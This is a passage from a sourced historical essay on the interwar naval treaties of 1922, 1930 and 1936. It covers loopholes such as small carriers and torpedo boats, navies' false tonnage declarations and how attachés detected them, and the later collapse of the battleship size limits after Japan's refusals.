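The London treaty of 1930 had already removed the minimum displacement for carriers by then. Its text on NavWeaps counts any surface warship built solely to carry aircraft as a carrier, "whatever its displacement". It also prohibits guns above 6.1 inches on carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so a navy could not use a small carrier as a heavy cruiser. These rules applied to *Ryujo* although Japan had begun her under the old ones.

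Japan therefore lost the advantage it had designed *Ryujo* for and kept a ship with many of the drawbacks. Even if *Akagi* and *Kaga* counted as only 27,000 tons each, including *Ryujo* at 7,900 tons reduced what Japan had left for other carriers from 27,000 tons to 19,100, enough for two ships of 9,550 tons each. Japan completed no other carrier of *Ryujo*'s type.

This definition was corrected faster than any other in the Washington treaty. It probably helped that only one such ship was under construction and that the Americans, who had noticed the same gap by January 1928, had not used it. Counting small carriers put Japan at some disadvantage but did not require any country to scrap a ship.

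Under the new definition, however, a cruiser or destroyer with a flight deck did not count as a carrier if carrying aircraft was not its only purpose. The treaty prohibited landing decks on existing capital ships.

### Torpedo boats under 600 tons

The London treaty closed one gap by setting totals for destroyers, but opened another by exempting surface warships of 600 tons or less. It also exempted ships between 600 and 2,000 tons, provided they did not carry torpedoes, were not designed for more than 20 knots, and had no gun above 6.1 inches and no more than four guns above 3 inches. The smaller ships faced no such conditions, presumably because the negotiators thought that a ship of that size could not do much harm.

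Japan was allowed 105,500 tons of destroyers, but its navy wanted more ships for torpedo attacks than this limit permitted. It therefore designed the Chidori class of torpedo boats to fit under the exemption, at a declared 535 tons. Each had four torpedo tubes and three 5-inch guns, half as many guns as a Fubuki-class destroyer, on less than a third of the tonnage.

Guns and torpedo tubes sit on or above the deck, so adding them to a small hull raises the ship's centre of gravity and weakens the force that rights her when she rolls. The torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in heavy weather on 12 March 1934, a few weeks after she entered service, and most of her crew died.

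The navy then investigated the stability of all its ships, which is why *Ryujo* was back in the dockyard that May. It rebuilt the Chidori class with ballast, lighter guns and fewer torpedo tubes, so the boats lost part of the armament that had made them attractive. Only four boats of this design entered service, so the exemption gave Japan about 2,100 tons of ships outside its destroyer total, equal to 2 per cent of that total.

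The treaty powers did not change the exemption while the treaty was in force. The most heavily armed design had proved unsafe at sea, but a navy could still have built any number of safer boats under 600 tons.

The treaty was only partly to blame for this. The exemption gave Japan a reason to make the boats small, but the Japanese navy decided how heavily to arm them. It could have built a safe torpedo boat of the same size with fewer weapons, and eventually did so when it rebuilt the class.

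### Germany's *Deutschland*

Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors had imposed in 1919, allowed it six old battleships and limited each replacement to 10,000 tons, but set no maximum calibre for its guns. The victors seem to have expected Germany to build coastal defence ships, which could carry heavy guns at that weight because they did not need to be fast.

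By December 1927 the German government was asking for £650,000 as the first instalment on a £4 million ship, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. This was almost certainly the future *Deutschland*, which Germany laid down in 1929 and completed in 1933. She carried six 11-inch guns and nominally displaced 10,000 tons, though her real tonnage was higher. Her designers saved weight by welding much of the hull, and her diesel engines gave her the range to attack merchant ships far from home. Germany built two more, *Admiral Scheer* and *Admiral Graf Spee*.

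No Washington power could simply copy *Deutschland*, because 11-inch guns would have made the copy a capital ship under the Washington treaty. It would have counted toward the country's capital ship total, and Britain, Japan and the United States could not begin any new capital ship during the building holiday. Most battleships could beat *Deutschland* but were too slow to catch her, while treaty cruisers were fast enough but had smaller guns. Only a few battlecruisers, including *Hood*, were both faster and stronger.

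Saving weight was expensive. At £4 million, the ship would have cost about £400 per nominal ton, compared with roughly £225 for *Nelson*, though differences in wages and exchange rates make this comparison rough. She also had thin armour. In December 1939 *Graf Spee* fought the British 8-inch cruiser *Exeter* and two smaller cruisers off the River Plate. *Graf Spee*'s 11-inch guns put *Exeter* out of the fight, but an 8-inch shell from *Exeter* went through *Graf Spee*'s armour, and her captain scuttled her a few days later.

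The Treaty of Versailles gave the victors no grounds to stop the programme as long as they accepted the declared tonnage. Germany offered to give up the design if it could join the Washington treaty with its own tonnage allowance, but France refused. France still had the right to build capital ships during the treaty's building holiday, and in December 1932 it laid down *Dunkerque*, the first of two ships of about 26,500 tons with 13-inch guns and enough speed to catch a *Deutschland*. Italy then laid down two battleships, each declared at 35,000 tons, in October 1934, and within months France was planning one of its own.

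## False declarations of size and how they came to light

The two battleships that Italy began in October 1934, *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, each displaced about 40,700 tons by the treaty's measure, though Italy had declared 35,000. Japan and Germany also declared false figures, in one case more than a third below the actual size. The naval treaties left each government to report the size of its own ships and gave the others no right to check the figures.

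### What governments had to report

The 1922 treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, required a country to report the size of each capital ship or aircraft carrier it built, first when it laid the ship down and again when it completed the ship. The second report should have disclosed any weight added during construction. The rule did not cover cruisers, even though the treaty limited their size. The London treaty of 1930 (text on NavWeaps) filled this gap by requiring similar reports on smaller warships, including the calibre of the largest gun, within a month of laying down and of completion.

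The London treaty of 1936 went further, according to *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of arms agreements between the wars by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It required governments to exchange their building programmes every year and to give details of each ship, including its speed, at least four months before laying the keel.

The same study found that none of the naval treaties created an agency to check compliance, and no sign that the negotiators had considered one. Navies relied instead on their attachés, the officers they posted to embassies abroad. If one country broke a treaty, the others were free of it as soon as they found out, and the treaties set no lesser penalty for minor breaches.

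### Declared and actual tonnage

The table gives standard displacement in round figures. Histories differ by several hundred tons on some of these ships, especially the Japanese cruisers.

| Ships | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess | Agreement that applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan: Myoko-class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,600 | 16% | Washington, 1922 |
| Japan: Takao-class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,400 | 14% | Washington, 1922 |
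| Japan: Mogami-class cruisers | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% | Washington, 1922, and London, 1930 |
| Japan: carrier *Soryu* | 10,050 | 15,900 | 58% | Washington, 1922 |
| Italy: Trento-class cruisers | 10,000 | 10,300 | 3% | Washington, 1922 |
| Italy: Zara-class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,300 to 11,700 | 13 to 17% | Washington, 1922 |
| Italy: Littorio-class battleships | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% | Washington, 1922 |
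| Germany: Hipper-class cruisers | 10,000 | 14,000 | 40% | Anglo-German, 1935 |
| Germany: *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% | Anglo-German, 1935 |
| Germany: *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% | Anglo-German, 1935 and 1937 |
| Britain: cruiser *Kent* | 10,000 | 10,600 | 6% | Washington, 1922 |
| United States: *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% | Washington, 1922 |

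The British figure is an estimate by the naval historian H. Trevor Lenton. SpurnWater71 (2019) quotes it on a model-makers' forum, in *New 1/350 kits from Trumpeter*. Lenton calculated it from *Kent*'s fully loaded weight of 14,197 tons, and doubted that the Admiralty had ever told the government about the excess. The Americans based their excess on a strained but fairly open reading of the treaty.

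*Soryu*, *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* were all below the maximum size for their types, so declaring them smaller helped their governments only under the limits on total tonnage. Japan's official figures for its carriers show this most clearly. It declared 26,900 tons each for *Akagi* and *Kaga* and 7,100 for *Ryujo*, which left 20,100 of its 81,000 tons. It then declared *Soryu* and her near-sister *Hiryu* at 10,050 tons each. Japan almost certainly got this number by dividing the remaining tonnage in half, not from the ship's design. *Soryu* entered service at the end of 1937, a year after the treaty had expired, but Japan had designed her and begun building her while it was in force.

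### Ships planned too heavy and ships that grew

Designers could badly misjudge a ship's weight, so an overweight ship is not proof of bad faith. The small Japanese cruiser *Yubari*, laid down in 1922, came out 419 tons over her designed weight, an error of nearly 14 per cent, according to *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis on American intelligence about Japan. Japan had no reason to make her heavier than planned, since at around 3,000 tons she was far below the limit for a cruiser, and no treaty then restricted total cruiser tonnage.

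Pyke adds that every Japanese cruiser design after *Yubari* had the same problem. The Myoko and Takao classes exceeded their declared weight by 14 to 16 per cent, about the same proportion as *Yubari*, so the excess may have been mostly error. But when Japan completed the Takao class in 1932, the London treaty required it to report the finished ships' displacement, and it still reported 10,000 tons.

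Japan understated the tonnage of *Mogami* through both deception and error. Its naval staff wanted the fighting power of a 10,000-ton cruiser on 8,500 tons, but the designers' first plan was already about 1,000 tons over, so the declared figure was false before construction began. The finished ship weighed 11,169 tons in what Pyke calls normal condition, which includes some fuel. During her trials in 1935, the hull distorted, welds failed and fuel tanks burst. Strengthening the class brought the ships to nearly 13,000 tons. Perhaps 1,000 of the first 2,500 excess tons were planned, and the rest came from attempting a design that could not be built at the intended weight.

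Italy deliberately exceeded the limit with the Zara class to get a more powerful ship. The Zaras' side armour was 150 millimetres thick, compared with 70 on the earlier Trento class.

The evidence about Germany comes from its own navy. An internal memorandum of 18 February 1938 compared the actual displacement of its new battleships with the figures it had given Britain. At the Nuremberg trial in 1946, Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy, did not dispute the violation. He explained that Germany could have only a few battleships and wanted them to be as hard to sink as possible, so the navy added internal walls (bulkheads) during construction, which made the ships heavier (Battleship Bismarck Website, *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*). Its designers also lacked experience because they had not built a large warship for many years. Raeder said he had regretted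 the change because the extra weight made the ships sit deeper in the water, and German river mouths were shallow.

This may explain some of the weight, but it does not explain the false reports. The memorandum was written before any of the four ships entered service, so the navy had time to correct its figures. According to the trial transcript on PHDN, it also lists a third, larger design at 56,200 tons, declared as 46,850. Germany had not yet laid down a ship of that size, so the design could not have gained weight during construction. All three designs were about 20 per cent heavier than the figures meant for Britain, which looks more like deliberate policy than accident.

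The 1968 American study nevertheless concluded that the parties appeared to have honoured the naval treaties, and that the evidence did not support the Nuremberg charges about German battleships. Raeder's admission contradicts the second conclusion. The study also found far more violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which had inspectors, than of the naval treaties, which had none. It attributed the difference to consent, because the victors had imposed Versailles on Germany while the naval powers had negotiated their limits. Consent probably mattered, but inspectors also find violations that would otherwise go unrecorded, and the study counted only detected violations.

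### *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

In August 1936 aviation fuel exploded aboard the Italian Zara-class cruiser *Gorizia*, which was on duty off Spain during the civil war, and blew out part of her bow. She went to the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. According to the history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, naval personnel and dockyard workers there could easily see that she was much heavier and better armoured than Italy had declared. They quietly reported this to their superiors, but Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised it with Italy.

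A blog is weak evidence of what Eden did, but the discovery itself is plausible. *Gorizia*'s real standard displacement was about 11,700 tons, and dockyard staff have to know a ship's weight and underwater shape to dock her safely. The explosion had also torn the hull open, and her armour would have been visible if the damage reached it.

The Washington treaty still had four months left, so Britain could have accused Italy of breaking it but had little to gain. Nobody could make the ship lighter, and the formal remedy was to abandon a treaty that was about to expire. Britain also wanted Italy to join the 1936 treaty, which Italy did in December 1938.

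When Italy joined, Britain told its ambassador that it did not intend to build battleships above 40,000 tons unless another European country did, according to the Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938). Italy's two new battleships already exceeded that figure by about 700 tons.

### What attachés could see

In the 1920s Japan was fairly open with American attachés. They visited the naval base at Sasebo almost every year, talked to Japanese officers and sometimes saw ships at close range. In 1929 one attaché got near enough to the new cruiser *Haguro*, of the Myoko class, to correct mistakes in American drawings of it. Japan's published naval budgets were also almost always truthful, so the Americans could follow how many ships it was building.

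After an open visit in February 1931, the Americans did not inspect Sasebo again for almost five years. In 1936 the attaché got into some workshops only by protesting to the commander, and he reported learning nothing of value. In 1937 the Japanese kept the Americans away from the building slips and dry docks.

Attachés were best at observing what was above the waterline. The British government's published list of foreign fleets for 1927 gave Japan's 10,000-ton cruisers eight 8-inch guns each. Unofficial yearbooks gave them ten, and the British navy adopted the correct figure the following year (Hansard, 1928). No similar correction followed for the cruisers' weight. The American navy's wartime recognition handbook had accurate drawings of Japanese cruisers, but Pyke found that it underestimated the displacement, speed or both of every class of heavy cruiser.

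The Americans had the same difficulty with older battleships. When Japan rebuilt its fleet between the mid-1920s and the mid-1930s, the Americans noticed most of the changes but missed several thousand tons of added weight per ship. They also did not realise that the Kongo class could now make 30 knots instead of 26. But they did learn the speed of the rebuilt *Nagato* by listening to Japanese radio messages during its trials in 1936.

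A false tonnage could also make accurate intelligence look wrong. In April 1940 the American attaché in Tokyo correctly reported that the Mogami class now carried ten 8-inch guns and had been designed for the change from the start. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report because it did not believe the ships could bear the weight of the new turrets. The Americans thought *Mogami* was an 8,500-ton ship with a weak hull, and for such a ship the objection would have been reasonable. They did not get a good estimate of the ship's real size until June 1942, from photographs of its wrecked sister ship *Mikuma* at the battle of Midway.

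British assessments of Japanese carriers were no better. One assessment, described in a history excerpted on Weapons and Warfare, correctly counted eight carriers but underestimated the displacement of *Soryu*, *Hiryu* and *Ryujo* by about 40 per cent. It also put the eight ships' combined aircraft at 362, while the Japanese navy's figure was 473.

### Why weight was easier to hide than numbers

A ton of sea water takes up 35 cubic feet. With dimensions in feet, a ship's displacement in tons is therefore:

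displacement = length × beam × draught × fullness ÷ 35

Draught is the depth of the hull below the waterline. Fullness is the share of a box with the hull's length, beam (width) and draught that the hull fills. An observer with good photographs can work out length and, less exactly, beam. Draught and fullness are harder to work out because they depend mostly on the part of the hull that is under water.

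In November 1935 Germany's attaché in London told the Admiralty that *Scharnhorst* had a length of 226 metres, a beam of 30 metres and a displacement of 26,000 tons, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025). The 1938 memorandum, in a translation held by Harvard Law School, gives the same length and beam. It lists separate actual and declared figures only for displacement and draught. Germany had reported the true length and beam, which a photograph would show, and understated the draught by a metre.

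That metre accounts for nearly all of the 5,300-ton excess. A slice of water 226 metres long, 30 metres wide and one metre deep has a volume of 6,780 cubic metres. A warship's hull tapers towards the ends and fills perhaps three-quarters of that volume, so a metre of its depth displaces about 5,000 tons of water.

Standard displacement excluded fuel, which made outside checks even harder. An observer who saw a ship floating deep could not tell whether it was carrying extra steel or extra oil. A Myoko-class cruiser weighed about 3,300 tons more fully loaded than in standard condition, twice the amount by which its actual standard displacement exceeded the declared figure.

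Outsiders could detect a very large lie about a ship's size. *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* had begun as replacement ships of the *Deutschland* type, and Raeder agreed at Nuremberg that any expert who saw them at sea would realise they had grown from 10,000 tons to 26,000. An excess of a fifth is much harder to see, because adding 20 per cent to a ship's weight makes it only about 6 per cent longer if it is enlarged equally in every direction.

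An extra ship would have been much harder to hide than an overweight one. A cruiser occupies a slipway for a year or more, appears in the budget, needs a crew of hundreds and must eventually go to sea. No party is known to have hidden an entire cruiser or capital ship while a treaty bound it. But an accurate count depended on access to the shipyards. In October 1939, after Japan had left the treaties and closed its yards, the American attaché reported eight capital ships under construction when Japan had laid down only two, *Yamato* and *Musashi*.

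Secrecy also led to suspicion where there was no breach. Japan did not let foreign naval officers tour the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, and many Americans thought it was fortifying them in violation of Article XIX. The 1968 study reports that Japanese records did not support this. American officers who had scorned the idea of inspection gradually came to want it.

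Because a total limit is a sum of declared sizes, a country that understated the size of each ship also understated its total:

true total = declared total × (1 + average excess)

Japan declared 108,400 tons of 8-inch cruisers under the London treaty, or 60 per cent of the American allowance. The eight largest together weighed about 12,000 tons more than declared, which is more than the weight of one treaty cruiser. This brought Japan's real total to nearly 67 per cent of the American allowance, close to the 70 per cent it had asked for but not been given. Japan also under-declared the four Mogamis, which counted in the class with smaller guns, by about 10,000 tons in total.

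Raeder testified that Germany had stayed within its total tonnage limit until the war, and this seems to be true even at the ships' real weight. Germany was allowed 183,750 tons of capital ships, 35 per cent of Britain's 525,000. Its four new battleships and three *Deutschland*-type ships came to 152,000 tons on the declared figures, or 176,000 tons using the battleships' real weights. Germany therefore had about 8,000 tons left instead of the 32,000 that Britain would have calculated.

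### Why governments seldom protested

Intelligence officers often had suspicions rather than measurements, and a protest might have shown the other country how they got their information. Even with proof, a government had to decide whether about a thousand extra tons on a cruiser was worth losing a treaty that limited whole fleets. Britain and the United States would also have had to answer questions about their own ships, such as *Lexington* and *Nelson*, with its water-filled compartments.

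Britain had political reasons to avoid looking closely at Germany. A popular history excerpted on Weapons and Warfare argues that trusting Germany's figures for *Bismarck* was easier while Britain was trying to appease Hitler, and also cheaper, because the truth might have obliged Britain to build larger ships. The excerpt offers little evidence of what particular officials thought, but both motives are believable. The Admiralty had wanted a naval agreement with Germany partly to get reliable information about German shipbuilding, so it had some reason to believe the information it received.

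Governments were willing to complain about another country's shipbuilding when they could make use of the reply. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to disclose its building plans, and Britain warned that it would build beyond the treaty limits if Japan did not (Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*). Japan refused. It was no longer bound by any naval treaty, so the three governments could not accuse it of a breach, but its refusal gave them grounds to build larger ships under the 1936 treaty's escalator clause.

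### What the extra tonnage was worth

Extra tonnage was most useful when the designers had planned for it. The Zara class had side armour almost 2 inches thicker than the thickest on *Pensacola*, partly because Italy exceeded the limit and partly because it saved weight by giving the Zaras engines of 95,000 horsepower, compared with 150,000 in the Trentos. A fair comparison would be with a slow, well-armoured cruiser of exactly 10,000 tons, and the Zaras' advantage over that ship would be smaller. The armour did not help much in the class's most important battle, off Cape Matapan in March 1941, when British battleships surprised *Zara* and her sister *Fiume* at night and destroyed them with 15-inch guns.

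Weight that a ship gained by accident was worth much less than weight her designers had planned. It made her float deeper and reduced her speed and sometimes her stability. Pyke thinks Japan violated the treaty badly with the Mogami class yet missed many of the benefits, because the designers had not been free to plan a larger ship from the start. The ships became effective heavy cruisers after their reconstruction, but by then Japan could have built ships of that size openly.

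The cap on total tonnage limited how much a country could gain across its whole fleet by understating the size of its ships. If Germany had filled its 35 per cent allowance with ships 20 per cent heavier than declared, it would have had 42 per cent of Britain's permitted tonnage. This is consistent with the view in Naval Gazing (2019) that cheating was extensive but did not make the treaties a bad bargain for Britain and the United States. Japan's hidden cruiser tonnage was more serious because both the Japanese and American navies had thought the difference between 60 and 70 per cent of American tonnage could be decisive.

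Even so, Japan probably gained more from a weapon that no treaty limited. Its Type 93 torpedo, in service from 1935, carried nearly 500 kilograms of explosive, left almost no wake, and could travel up to 40 kilometres on its slower settings. American attachés tried for years to learn how good Japanese torpedoes were, but their hosts lied to them when they visited the Japanese navy's torpedo school in 1937.

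## Unit limits alone: the 1936 treaty

The treaties of 1922 and 1930 both expired on 31 December 1936, ending the limits on total tonnage. Britain, the United States and France replaced the treaties with one that limited only the size and guns of individual ships.

### Japan's demand for a common upper limit

In October 1934, at talks to prepare for the next naval conference, Japan proposed replacing the ratio with a "common upper limit", the same maximum total tonnage for every navy. That December, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it made the same proposal when the conference opened in London a year later.

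Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief Japanese delegate, argued that an agreement could be fair only if it discarded the ratio and recognised every country's defence equally, according to the New Zealand Herald. Japan wanted a total so low that it would have to scrap ships itself. It offered small adjustments for countries with greater needs, and was even willing to let Britain exceed the limit because of its empire. But Hall reports that Japan's delegates had instructions to sign nothing without parity with the United States.

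Japan apparently wanted the right to an equal navy more than it wanted the ships. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* reports that Japan's foreign minister said in September 1934 that the country had no intention of building a fleet as large as Britain's or America's. The minister had an obvious reason to be reassuring, but Japan could hardly have afforded such a fleet. Japanese officers and nationalists had resented their country's "inferior" ratio since 1922, and the London treaty of 1930 had set off a political crisis that helped bring down civilian government.

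In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Norman Davis replied for the United States that equal navies do not give equal security, because a country's defence also depends on its distance from other powers, its bases, its coastline and how scattered its possessions are. A country in a naturally strong position with a navy equal to its rivals' would have far more than it needed for defence. He added that a common upper limit was itself a ratio, with the same share for every country. The British objected that they had sea routes all over the world to protect, and warned that a universal limit would entitle every country to build up to equality with its neighbours, according to Papers Past's *Impasse Reached*.

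Davis had the better argument on the military question. Both navies believed that 70 per cent of American strength might be enough for Japan close to home, so parity would have given it a large margin. Hall thinks the ratio and the freeze on fortifications had already made Japan superior off the Chinese coast. Japan therefore did not need parity to defend itself, but no calculation of tonnage could have answered the complaint about status.

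The other delegations rejected the proposal, and Japan left the conference on 15 January 1936. Agreement on new totals faced other obstacles too. Davis (1936) told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that only Britain and the United States were willing to renew the existing limits and ratios. France refused because of an agreement Britain had made with Germany.

### Germany's 35 per cent

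The Treaty of Versailles limited the German navy to 108,000 tons. In November 1934 Hitler told the British ambassador that he wanted a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's, or roughly 400,000 tons, and he repeated the figure publicly in May 1935. Britain would have preferred Germany to declare a building programme for the next seven years, because Britain had just stopped defending ratios in its talks with Japan and did not want to start again with another country.

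When talks opened in London on 4 June 1935, the German delegate, Joachim von Ribbentrop, demanded that Britain recognise the 35 per cent figure before he would discuss anything else. The leading British negotiators decided over lunch that they had no choice, and the cabinet agreed the next day. The resulting limit was:

German total ≤ 0.35 × British total

This was a limit on total tonnage, but once Britain's own totals expired, Germany's ceiling rose whenever Britain enlarged its fleet. For every 100,000 tons Britain added, Germany could add 35,000, enough for a battleship.

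Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the head of the British navy, supported the agreement because he calculated that Britain could still fight Japan and Germany at once. Japan's fleet was 64 per cent the size of Britain's and Germany's would be 35 per cent, making 99 per cent together. This held only while Japan stayed at 64 per cent, and Japan had already given notice to end the treaty that kept it there. The Admiralty told the cabinet that its advice depended on Japan staying at that ratio, but Hall found that ministers did not fully discuss this.

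Britain had also hoped to slow German building. Two weeks after the cabinet's decision, the Germans said they intended to reach 35 per cent by 1942, which they called the slowest programme they would consider. Germany launched the first of 12 new submarines on 15 June, and it joined the fleet two weeks later. Germany must have started building it well before Britain agreed, while the Treaty of Versailles still barred Germany from having any submarines.

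France was furious that Britain had approved a breach of Versailles, and refused to negotiate about navies for six months. That ended any realistic hope of new limits on total tonnage in Europe. In July 1935 Britain formally renounced ratios and made limits on the size of ships its main aim. Hall suggests that the German agreement had an accidental benefit, because the British knew what size of German navy to expect and so may have avoided building extra battleships with money they later needed for aircraft. This is speculative, but Britain was choosing between battleships and aircraft at the time.

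### The terms of the treaty

The United States, France and most of the British Empire signed the new treaty in London on 25 March 1936. The limits below applied to new ships and were due to last until the end of 1942. They come from NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

| Class | Largest ship | Largest gun | Change from earlier treaties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleships | 35,000 tons | 14 inches, or 16 if Japan or Italy refused | Guns down from 16 inches |
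| Aircraft carriers | 23,000 tons | 6.1 inches | Down from 27,000 tons and 8 inches |
| Cruisers | 8,000 tons | 6.1 inches | Down from 10,000 tons and 8 inches |
| Submarines | 2,000 tons | 5.1 inches | None, but the exceptions for larger ones ended |

The treaty also set a minimum for battleships. Until 1943, no party could begin one of less than 17,500 tons or with main guns below 10 inches. Since cruisers had to stop at 8,000 tons, this left a wide gap in the permitted sizes:

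size ≤ 8,000 tons, or 17,500 ≤ size ≤ 35,000 tons

The gap ruled out both the 10,000-ton treaty cruiser and ships like Germany's *Deutschland*. A navy that wanted something stronger than an 8,000-ton cruiser had to pay for a small battleship more than twice that size. The treaty still allowed ships of up to 8,000 tons to carry guns larger than 8 inches, an exception that suited slow coastal-defence vessels.

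Stopping the construction of large cruisers favoured the United States, which had the most 8-inch cruisers, and European delegates feared that their countries could never catch up. Perhaps for this reason, the cruiser limit was easy to escape. If a party thought that the amount of cruiser building by any country threatened its security, it could notify the others and go back to building 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and the others could then do the same. So although the treaty did not limit total tonnage, a country could abandon the size limit because a rival was building too many ships.

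The new definitions also closed some older gaps. Any surface warship above 100 tons that carried torpedoes now belonged to a limited class, so a torpedo boat like Japan's Chidori would no longer have been exempt. A ship counted as a carrier if its main purpose was to carry aircraft, even if it had other purposes. But these corrections achieved much less than they would have in 1930, because the 1936 treaty did not limit total tonnage.

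The rest of the treaty set rules for exchanging building programmes and giving four months' notice of each new ship. This notice did not have to cover armour. If a country made an important change to a design before laying the keel, the four months started again. Britain had wanted countries to declare several years of building in advance, which would have restored something like limits on total tonnage, but France would accept only annual notice.

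Even so, four months' notice was useful. A battleship took three years or more to build, so rivals would learn of a new type long before it entered service and would have time to start one of their own.

### The case for limiting size alone

The argument for a unit limit without a total is that it protects the fleet a country already has. Britain had learned this from its battleship *Dreadnought*, completed in 1906. It carried ten heavy guns when most battleships had four, and it made every older battleship look obsolete, including Britain's large stock. Germany could then compete in building the new type from almost the same starting point.

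In 1936 Britain and the United States had 15 capital ships each, while Japan had nine in service and one partly disarmed as a training ship. If Japan built a ship that none of those 30 could fight, navies would be compared by their ships of the new type, and the British and American lead in older ships would count for much less. If every country kept its new ships to 35,000 tons each, old battleships would still be weaker than new ones, but their owners could replace them gradually.

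Foreign naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build one or more ships of 50,000 tons to make existing types obsolete and so achieve "qualitative parity" (Grew, 1936, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). In the same month, Japan's navy minister said that his country was not trying to match anyone in numbers.

In April 1938, when the 35,000-ton limit was about to end, British officers insisted that any reasonable limit on ship size, "even a high one", was better than none, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*.

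Japan replied to the three governments in February 1938 that limiting size alone would lead countries to build more ships instead, as Papers Past's *Details Refused* reports. A competition in numbers favors the country with the most money and shipyards. Days earlier, a navy spokesman had said that countries with smaller resources needed "special classes of warships" to defend themselves, according to the Evening Star's *Japan's Naval Policy* (1938). Japan hoped to offset a larger American fleet with bigger ships, which a size limit would have ruled out.

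### The gun limit and the 14-inch ships

The 14-inch gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted it by the time the new treaty took effect, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Early in 1937 Britain told Japan that every other important naval power had agreed to 14 inches, apart from an exception for two Soviet battleships. Japan refused at the end of March, according to Papers Past's *Naval Armament Programmes*.

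Britain was already building the King George V class with 14-inch guns and kept them, because changing to larger guns would have delayed the ships by about 18 months. The United States had made its North Carolina design easy to alter and gave the two ships 16-inch guns, but their armour could protect them only against 14-inch shells. Both classes had a weakness because their countries had planned around a limit that one outsider could remove.

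The tonnage limit for each battleship stayed at 35,000 tons. According to Navy General Board, designers in 1937 were trying to fit 16-inch guns, high speed and armour that could resist 16-inch shells within that limit. The American South Dakota class managed it with a short, cramped hull.

### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Raising the tonnage limit was harder. Under Article 25, a party could exceed it if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. The party had to notify the other parties, give its reasons and wait three months while they tried to keep the change as small as possible.

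By February 1938, members of Parliament were asking about reports that Japan was building 43,000-ton battleships (Hansard, 1938). Japan would neither confirm nor deny the reports. The American secretary of state admitted that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*), and France could not confirm one either.

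Hull's first idea was to use Article 26, which covered any other change of circumstances. It did not require proof about Japanese ships, but its wording allowed a country to change only its building programme, not the size of its battleships. The three governments eventually used Article 25 and treated Japan's silence as a reason to believe the reports. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed saying that Japan's refusal left them "no alternative". Japan had already replied that it was illogical to assume a country was building such ships merely because it would not discuss them. This was a fair objection to the reasoning, although the reports were right in substance.

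Japan laid down *Yamato* on 4 November 1937. The ship displaced around 65,000 tons, nearly twice the Washington treaty's limit, and carried 18.1-inch guns. Building it breached neither the Washington treaty, which had expired ten months earlier, nor the 1936 treaty, which Japan never signed. Hall says the keel was laid at about the end of 1934, which would have been a clear breach, but this probably confuses construction with the start of design work, which no treaty prohibited.

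The Americans at first wanted no new limit. The French feared that without one, other European navies would build larger battleships and the competition might spread to smaller ships. Britain wanted a lower limit than it got. In May Hull accepted 45,000 tons as the lowest figure the United States could agree to, and Britain, France and the United States signed an agreement to that limit on 30 June 1938. The 16-inch gun limit did not change. Hansard (1938) records that Germany accepted the same terms that day.

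The new limit was 2,000 tons above the rumoured size of the Japanese ships and about 20,000 tons below their actual size. The United States designed the Iowa class, which it ordered in 1939, to the full limit. Britain designed two 40,000-ton ships but never finished them because of the war. France said it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European country went higher, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, but Italy and Germany had already done so in secret.

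### How much depended on Japan

Both increases in the battleship limits followed a Japanese refusal, which suggests that the treaty failed because a major builder was outside it. As a rough comparison, nobody raised the limits for carriers or submarines before the war. Britain built the carrier *Illustrious* to the 23,000-ton limit and reduced its new cruisers from about 10,000 tons to 8,000 in the Fiji class. So a size limit could change what a country built even without a limit on total tonnage.

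But the signatories did not always change a limit when a country outside the treaty exceeded it. Japan's new carriers *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku* were 2,000 tons over the 1936 carrier limit, which the signatories kept. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that Chatfield had said informally that the Admiralty regarded battleships as the dominant question. Navies could tolerate a larger foreign ship if they thought its class less decisive or did not know its true size.

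Concessions to countries that joined also weakened the terms. To bring in the Soviet Union, Britain let it keep its Far Eastern fleet outside the agreement, put 16-inch guns on battleships and build seven cruisers with 7.1-inch guns. Germany obtained the right to five large cruisers instead of three. Hall concludes that the treaty had no effect on what its signatories built, because it prohibited only what they did not want or could not do. The smaller British cruisers are evidence that it had some effect. His conclusion fits battleships better, since the United States would not accept a limit below the size it wanted.

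The treaty did nothing to restrain the number of ships. Three weeks before signing it, Britain published a programme that included seven new battleships, 20 cruisers and four carriers, and planned to more than triple annual spending on construction by 1939. All these ships could comply with the treaty's size limits. Britain wanted so many because of Japan and Germany, but even if both had signed, the treaty would have allowed every country to build as many ships as it could afford.

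The terms were also part of the reason Japan stayed out. It had told Britain in 1935 that it could not consider limits on ship size without limits on total tonnage. Under size limits alone, Japan would have had to compete in numbers of ships against a much richer country. Adding limits on total tonnage would have removed that objection only if Japan had accepted the figures, and it would not accept less than equality with the United States.

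## How far the limits restrained naval building

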